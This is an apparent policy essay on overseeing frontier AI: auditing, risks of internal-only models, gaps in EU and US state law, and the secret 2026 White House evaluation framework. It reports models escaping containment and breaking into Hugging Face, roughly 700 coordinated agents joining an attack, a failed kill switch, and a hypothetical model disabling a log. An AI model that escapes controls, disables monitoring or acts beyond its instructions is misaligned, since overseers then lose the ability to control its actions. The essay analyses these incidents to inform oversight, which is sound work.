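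Wider access also gives more people the chance to leak a secret. Companies can reduce this risk without keeping auditors out. Anthropic gave the METR team company hardware and a place to work, so the evaluators did not need to take sensitive files away. Cotra adds that some spread of information between competitors is desirable. Researchers at one company read others' published reports to learn how to monitor or train their own models safely, but often find too little detail to copy the methods. But the same detail may show a rival how to build a stronger model, so the case for sharing is strongest for methods that make models safer without making them much more capable.

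The complaint about box-ticking is more serious, because a law that holds a company to its own framework gives the company a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz relays the campaigner Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had kept every promise in such a document, and readers might mistake this for a finding that its models were safe.

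Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verification, for a related reason. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor with a checklist would check the wrong things, so Cotra would have outside investigators work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence inside the company.

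Checklists are still useful because they don't require a way to measure a model's aims. Someone can confirm how much computation a training run used, whether a filter was switched on, or whether a report left out a failed test. An auditor who had routinely checked the biological filters might have noticed within weeks that they were not running on contractors' conversations.

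## AI systems used only inside the companies that build them

An auditor can compare a released model with what its developer has reported about it. If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, auditors have no public product to test, customers can't complain about it, outside researchers can't probe it, and competitors can't reverse-engineer it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where a company has to send the regulator its trial plans before testing a drug on people.

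### Why internal use can be riskier

A model often has fewer safeguards inside the company than outside. Researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals interfere with their work. The company may also let the model read private code, start training runs or direct other models.

Relaxing the safeguards can be reasonable, because a company knows who its employees are and has less need to guard against a stranger asking for help with a virus. But the model may still do something that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one such case, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had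 told them to target the company.

Internal use also affects later products. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or hacked model doing AI research could distort safety studies, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data for its successor. Customers might then receive a product with a fault that came from a model used only inside the company.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper looked for gaps in the EU, California and New York rules and in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025.

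The first gap is unclear scope. The federal bill defines deploying a model as releasing it from the developer's custody, and it relies on a ban on deployment as its penalty. That penalty has no effect on a company whose model never leaves its custody. Laws in California and New York do cover internal use, requiring large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results.

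The second gap is that regulators assess a system at one moment, while the company keeps changing it. A company has to keep a model it sells fairly stable for customers, but its engineers can fine-tune an internal model every day, connect it to other models and make dozens of variants. Suppose an internal model completes 30 percent of long research tasks, and 60 small changes each raise that rate by 1 percent of its previous value. The model then completes about 55 percent. No single change looks important, and the rules largely let the company decide which changes are important enough to report.

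The third gap is that EU officials know less than the developer about a model that stays inside the company. For such a model, they mainly receive a general description of how the company manages risk. The developer does not have to submit the detailed report on the model's abilities and test results until it places the model on the market.

### How the rules can go in a circle

Kwon and Casper argue that unclear jurisdiction and missing information can trap a regulator in a circle:

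1. A law covers a system only if certain facts are true of it, such as how much computation went into its training or what the company uses it for.
2. If the company has not released the system, only the company knows those facts.
3. The regulator can demand facts only about systems that the law covers.
4. To use that power, the regulator therefore has to know the facts that it wants to demand.

Under the federal bill, for example, the Energy Department could demand code, training data and model weights from any covered developer, but it would first have to know which developers to ask. A company could break the law for years by secretly running a powerful internal system, and officials might learn of it only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

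A law can avoid this circularity by requiring companies to report first. Tax authorities don't know what people earn until they file a return, so the law requires everyone above a certain income to file and punishes those who don't. Compliance then depends, as with taxes, on both the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. Regulators also have some clues about where to look, because few companies can afford to train frontier models and those that do need enormous numbers of chips. Kwon and Casper's argument is therefore more convincing about unknown systems than about unknown companies.

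Several measures help, but each leaves something out.

| Measure | What the regulator gets | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (New York, from 2027) | The names of large developers, renewed every two years | Which models they run internally, and how capable those models are |
| Quarterly summaries (California and New York) | The company's own account of catastrophic risks from internal use | The test results behind the account, and changes between reports |
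| Incident reports | Notice of serious failures soon after the company discovers them | Normal operation, and failures the company doesn't notice |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | What safety staff have seen | Problems that staff don't recognise, and the knowledge of staff whom the law doesn't protect |
| Power to demand files | Code, data and model weights | Systems that the regulator doesn't know to ask about |

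The measures work better together. A regulator can learn whom to ask from registrations and what to ask about from summaries, then demand files to look more closely. If a summary is false, an employee may be the only person who can say so.

### A year inside an invented company

Suppose a company that earns $2 billion a year from older models finishes a much stronger one in January. Training the model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the legal threshold in California and New York. The company decides not to sell it, and 400 of its researchers use it to write code and run experiments. Engineers fine-tune it every week, and by June there are 30 variants. In August, one of them turns off a log that was slowing down its experiments. An engineer notices nine days later, turns the log back on and tells a manager. In December, the company still hasn't released the model.

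If both state laws apply all year, New York knows from the register that the company is a large developer, and both states receive four summaries of the risks from internal use. They therefore know considerably more than the circularity argument alone implies. But the company wrote the summaries, and neither law sets up a way to check them. The summaries do not have to include how many variants exist or how long each works without supervision.

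The states probably don't hear about the log, because the event harmed nobody. California also requires reports of some cases where a model deceives its developer, but the company would be the first to judge whether this was such a case. The engineer could go to the authorities, but California's AI law protects staff whose work involves managing the most serious safety risks, and an engineer who maintains research software may not qualify.

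Now suppose the company sells nothing and operates on $3 billion from investors. It has no revenue, so it falls below the $500 million threshold for registration and quarterly summaries. The revenue test works well for companies with products, but it misses a company that uses its only model internally.

A test based on spending would cover both versions of the company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes federal rules for any developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

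### What outsiders learned in 2026

OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about its internal problems in 2026, so its record shows how such information becomes public. The table compares the date of each event with the date outsiders learned of it.

| What happened at OpenAI | When | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
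| Staff using a long-running model saw failures that earlier tests had missed | By July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| A research model got out of a restricted training environment | 20 September 2026 | Within about a week |

All this information came from OpenAI. The first disclosure took up to eleven months and was one of six that Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. On the same day, OpenAI promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no explicit disclosure standards. The company can therefore change the deadlines at any time.

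OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described an earlier two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August, and acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve.

TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that OpenAI's incident report linked the September training pause to a model's escape from containment on the 20th, and that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 28 September 2026).

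The public learned most of the details of those safeguards after training had resumed. On 23 October, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported one of the main changes. OpenAI's fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on 18 November, seven weeks after the pause ended. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The second claim is especially useful to a regulator, who could ask for a demonstration and time it.

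OpenAI's account also suggests a way to clarify the law's scope. Kwon and Casper worry that a model may gradually move from experiment to everyday use without any moment that counts as deployment. But OpenAI separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A law could require developers to notify a regulator at the review before internal deployment. It would also need to limit how long a company can use a model for real work while calling it research.

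OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Regulators could then read these documents long before a release. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, meaning a thorough argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

Journalists can sometimes find out about unreleased models before the company discloses them. Beaumont notes that the Wall Street Journal was first to report that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had planned to release that model, so reporters had a reason to ask about it. They have less reason to ask about a model that nobody expects the company to release.

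### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

European officials began with incidents that had affected outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported on 14 October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations' systems. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and it asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use. The questions show that the office can follow up a known incident, but they are weaker evidence that it could discover an internal problem with no outside victim.

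*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption excludes them. The Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a system on the market or puts it into service. Read literally, this seems to include a company testing an unreleased model's hacking abilities. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue about whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident.

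Kwon and Casper, writing before the incidents, argue that the exemption ends when the company starts using the model for its own work, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". A separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this would protect a model built to study deception, for example, but not one that helps a company develop commercial products.

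Kwon and Casper's reading is vulnerable because it relies on a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law that helps courts interpret it but doesn't create duties by itself. The Act's duties on general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the text there doesn't mention internal use. The recital treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

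The exemption therefore seems more likely to cover a brief test than months of everyday use. The hypothetical company would probably lose the exemption early in the year if its researchers worked in Paris. If they all worked in California and nobody in the EU used the model, the Act might not apply. The Commission reportedly plans formal investigations, which could help answer some of these questions.

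The AI Office has also begun to look beyond incidents. In November it gave an advisory forum an overview of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Regulators care about internal models partly because these models may speed up the development of more powerful ones. Google DeepMind has made two public statements about this that seem hard to reconcile.

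Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

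Both statements could be true. Suppose a lab gains 10 points a year on its index, but the next 10 points will take twice as much work. If AI supplies the extra work, the lab gains another 10 points the next year, instead of the five it would have gained without AI. AI is then a major factor in the gains, although progress hasn't sped up. The two statements may also cover different periods or involve different definitions of self-improvement.

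A regulator could conclude that AI does much of the company's development work and that people were still involved in most code changes in October. Without the same measurements for both months, it could not tell whether progress had begun to accelerate by late November. It would also want to know what the 12 percent of changes that needed no human help did, since correcting spelling matters less than changing the training process.

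Productivity figures can mislead in a similar way. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated that using Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. This doesn't mean that research went four times as fast. If AI made two-thirds of the work four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a 12-month project would still take six months.

### What developers could disclose

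Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, preparing training data or running evaluations. The list covers models that customers can also use, so that a company could not avoid the disclosures by selling a restricted version of the same model.

On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, and report their scores on tests relevant to AI research. It would also state the internal models' share of the computation it uses to run models internally. A sudden rise in scores or computation could be a sign to outsiders that the company is automating its research. But it could also reveal a new model to competitors long before its release, or encourage them to automate faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the details to auditors and regulators first and publishing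 rounded figures. Developers could report scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

Disclosures about usage would cover what work the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. These facts help outsiders judge how much damage an accident could do, but they might also reveal valuable working methods or embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries can't remove the risk of embarrassment, but think developers benefit when an outsider identifies a problem early. That is true when the company doesn't know about the problem, but a company that already knows may see little benefit in telling a regulator.

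Developers would also describe their safeguards and how hard they have tried to defeat them. Outside testing can be valuable. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing details of such weaknesses could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection, so the company could instead publish how long the testers worked, how many weaknesses they found and whether it has fixed them.

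Governance disclosures would include which uses the company bans, roughly how many employees have access, and what the company does when a model misbehaves. These facts should usually be the easiest to publish, because they reveal little about how to build a model. They matter because a small group of insiders could misuse a powerful model without anyone outside the company knowing the model exists.

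In October 2026, ARI proposed making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group's August blueprint had already described such a duty. Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. ARI adapted the idea from the reports that American public companies file for investors.

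The August plan favours figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computation that goes to autonomous research and the share of AI output that a person examines. Developers' own estimates of how many hours of human work AI has replaced would only supplement these figures. Developers would also have to report whether reviewers can realistically assess the amount of work they are given. If AI agents make 20,000 changes a day and each of 50 reviewers can properly check 20, the reviewers can check only 1,000 changes, or 5 percent. The company could truthfully say that people review its AI's work, but its filing would show how little of it they review.

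### The burden on research and the risk to secrets

An AI lab may run hundreds of small experiments in a week. Having to assess and report each one would slow research, including safety research. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) similarly objects that broad definitions of frontier AI can impose unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a narrow exemption could discourage useful experiments, while a broad one would let companies easily avoid the rules.

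One proposal is to base a company's duties on what its AI system does. A duty might begin when the company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. This would exempt most small experiments, but the regulator would depend on the company to report when a model had met one of these conditions. The alternative is to count the total computation the company uses to run a model. This would be harder for the company to manipulate, although heavy use isn't always dangerous.

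Quarterly totals would cost much less than a report on every experiment. If five people at $500,000 each prepared ARI's filings, they would cost $2.5 million a year. That is 2.5 percent of the training budget of a developer at the $100 million threshold, and 0.05 percent of a $5 billion budget. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to applying the duty to small labs, but a weak objection to applying it to the largest developers.

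The risk to trade secrets is more serious, because the filings would show where each leading company was directing its research. ARI proposes exempting trade secrets in the filings from freedom of information requests, requiring strong security, and publishing summaries only of the parts on safety, evaluation and oversight. These measures should keep the rest of the filings from competitors as long as the government can prevent leaks.

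Self-improvement is also hard to measure. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed federal framework relied on metrics for recursive self-improvement that did not yet exist. A reporting duty could start with things companies can already count, such as computation and human reviews, and add estimates of the overall speed-up once researchers have better methods.

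Companies may still worry that disclosing problems will get them into trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic received the Commission's questions after disclosing their incidents, and a company that had kept similar problems secret might have received none. ARI's blueprint says that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. But the regulator could still act on what the disclosure revealed, so a company with a serious problem would have a reason to hide it unless it expected to be caught.

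## When governments keep what they learn secret

Suppose the company in the first invented case voluntarily sends the regulator its memo about the office assistant that opened forbidden files. The regulator now knows about the fault, but a hospital about to buy the assistant does not, nor does a legislator drafting a bill on AI in hospitals, a judge hearing a case about a similar failure, or a regulator in another country where the company sells the same product.

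Government secrecy creates a second information asymmetry. Developers know things that the government does not, and government agencies know things that the legislature, the courts, other governments and the public do not. A reporting law narrows the first gap but can widen the second, because confidential reports, such as those developers send to California's emergency office, add to what only officials know. The second gap narrows only if agencies publish what they learn or have a duty to inform legislators and judges.

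Outsiders can easily misinterpret an agency's silence about a model. The agency may have found nothing wrong, found something serious, or never tested the model.

An agency can also keep its own rules secret, and the main American dispute of 2026 is about rules.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued over the order's secrecy, describes the order's terms in its *Complaint* (2026). Officials had 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define, and a voluntary framework for early access to those models. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else, and selected "trusted partners" would also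 get it early. The order did not designate the framework as classified.

The order also states that it does not require a licence to release a model. But Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that companies may find it hard to refuse, because doing so could damage their reputation and invite national security scrutiny. Companies soon saw an example of government intervention. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that officials had never used to restrict access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of trusted partners, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

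On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but would not describe it. The official said that things might be unclassified, but "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

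Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Companies that the White House had not invited still did not know the details. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, so an ally whose banks rely on American models might learn of a danger only when the public does.

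### Attempts to get it published

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. A week later, Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had written to the White House asking for the framework to be published. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter. In mid-September, the government released a first set of documents, totalling 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted.

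Members of Congress also sought information without success. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wanted answers about the industry's influence on the framework.

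On 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them from the government's index. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The remaining 28 tell AI labs which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

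The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, only parts of the document may be classified, or someone may have classified it later. A judge could determine whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the question. The government also cited an exemption that protects presidential communications and internal deliberations. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, had argued in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege.

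Even when a request succeeds, the answer may come too late to be useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days. At that rate, someone who asked about a model on the day its review began would get an answer about 140 days after the longest permitted review ended.

Congress has also had to make decisions without the details. Another result of the June order was GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It depends on legal protections for companies that share such information, and these were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Protect Democracy complained that legislators were debating an extension without having seen the terms on which companies take part.

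### The independence of the US testing centre

The government's own AI testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have also stopped publishing. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISSI to stop issuing public reports on models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

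In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. The centre had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

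The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement did not address whether White House staff can change the centre's findings.

An earlier report gives a more ordinary explanation for the change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, said three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, and a White House official mentioned coordination problems. Some people also think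 being closer to the president could bring more influence and money to the centre, which has a budget of only $10 million a year.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. The reports do not show that this has happened. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its findings with their own tests, so they would struggle to detect interference. A centre that answered to the White House but published its methods and results would be easier to trust than a formally independent one that published neither.

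### Why a government might keep quiet

A government that tests a model's hacking skills has to write down realistic attacks. Publishing them would help criminals, and publishing the results would show foreign intelligence services which attacks American defenders cannot yet stop. Developers could also train a model on published test questions. Thieves might use a list of trusted partners to find a powerful model before its release.

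Companies may also share less if they expect their information to become public. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for developers, calls the order's confidentiality and intellectual property protections critical for companies that fear public disclosure requests. The risk is greater in a voluntary programme because companies can leave it. A company might also tell an agency about a weakness but leave it out of a document that its rivals will read.

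These are strong reasons to protect test details and companies' files, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules. The invited companies have already seen the framework, so publishing it would not tell them anything new about what the government expects, or give the government any of their secrets. The government could redact any sensitive passages, which might include details of how officials store model weights, but it maintains that it cannot release any part of the document.

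Another defence of the secrecy, reported by The Daily Signal, is that the document is still evolving. That was plausible in August, when *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the companies as reviewing a "current draft". It becomes less persuasive the longer officials use the framework to make decisions. Agencies also often publish draft rules because they expect to change them.

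### What secrecy costs

Suppose the government holds one company's model for 30 days and clears a rival's in three. The first model may be more dangerous, its developer may have sent incomplete paperwork, the reviewers may have been busy, or the second company may have friends in the White House. Outsiders who know neither the criteria nor the reasons can't tell which explanation is right, so secrecy can protect a corrupt reviewer and also damage an honest one's reputation. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such doubts arise whether the government approves a model or blocks it.

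Secrecy also leaves some companies knowing less than their competitors. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House left most smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. The disadvantage is probably modest for open-source developers, because the framework reportedly excludes open models. It is larger for a small company building a closed model that may be capable enough to fall under the framework, because the company cannot tell investors whether to expect a 30-day delay, while OpenAI and Anthropic can plan for one. Businesses that buy AI are also affected. For example, a bank may not know that a competitor got a new model weeks earlier as a trusted partner.

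Secrecy makes it harder for courts and legislatures to correct an agency. A developer challenging a decision in court has to show that the agency broke a rule or exceeded its powers, which is difficult if the developer doesn't know what the rule is or where the powers come from. Members of Congress can demand answers only if they know what to ask about.

When governments keep their AI tests secret, outside scientists cannot learn from them. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts the same day. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Other researchers could immediately start looking for similar behaviour in other models. However, Protect Democracy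 pointed out that they could not find out whether the government's review tests for it. They may therefore duplicate the government's work or miss a danger that officials already know about.

### Publishing the rules but not the tests

Several critics would accept partial secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. De Mooy develops this into a proposal, citing export controls as precedent. For decades, the US government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels at which its export rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified.

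| Information | Main risk of publishing it | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and detailed results | Helps attackers, and lets developers train for the test | The general areas that the tests cover |
| Threshold for review | Developers may stay just below it | The types of ability that count, with a rough computation screen |
| Timeline | Very little | When the clock starts, the limit, and what happens at the end |
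| Trusted partners | Reveals customer lists and possible targets for theft | Selection criteria and the number of partners |
| Outcome | May tell rivals that a model is unusually powerful | The decision and a short reason |

The precedent is weakest on thresholds, because an encryption company knows the exact length of its keys before it sells anything, while an AI developer cannot know as precisely whether a model will be good at hacking. The developer does know how much computation it has used, but a computation threshold can miss strong models. According to Kaplan's December disclosure, Anthropic trained some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy wants computation used only as a first screen, alongside published categories of dangerous ability. OpenAI's public definition of "Critical" cybersecurity ability shows that a developer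 can describe such a category without teaching anyone to hack.

Published limits can also have side effects. In the 1990s, American software companies sold foreign customers versions with deliberately weak encryption to comply with export rules. Some systems still supported the weak encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it. But a bad limit might last longer if it were secret. Because this one was public, cryptographers could argue that it was too low, and the government eventually relaxed it.

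Timelines are an easier problem. The June order allows up to 30 days, but De Mooy notes that it does not define when that period starts or what would justify extending it. De Mooy would have the model released automatically when time ran out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. That seems a fair way to prevent indefinite delay, provided the government has a power it can use if testers find something alarming on the last day.

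Publishing outcomes would help, but statistics alone would reveal little favouritism. Suppose officials review 12 models in a year, six from companies close to the administration and six from others, and restrict three. It would look suspicious if all three came from the second group, but choosing models at random would produce that result about 9 percent of the time. Those three models might also be more dangerous than the rest. With so few cases, written reasons would be more useful than statistics because readers could examine each decision.

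Publishing more about procedure would not show whether the classified tests are any good. Somebody independent with a security clearance would have to examine them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* raises the related concern that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. De Mooy suggests requiring officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report as promised. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Either measure would inform people outside the executive branch without informing attackers, though Congress would need staff who could understand the information it received.

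### What Britain's institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can test models and publicly report what it finds. As 高 notes, the institute published a test report shortly before the White House meeting in August, warning of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. The institute is part of a government department, so closeness to ministers does not by itself prevent publication. However, it has about eight times the American centre's budget, and writing a report that is safe to publish takes staff time.

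In late 2024, the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, joined the British institute in publishing results from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both institutes depended on the companies' cooperation and could choose what to leave out. In a May 2024 report, the British institute gave results for five models but replaced their names with colours. Scientists could learn from the report how far such models had come, but a hospital choosing between them could not have told which was which.
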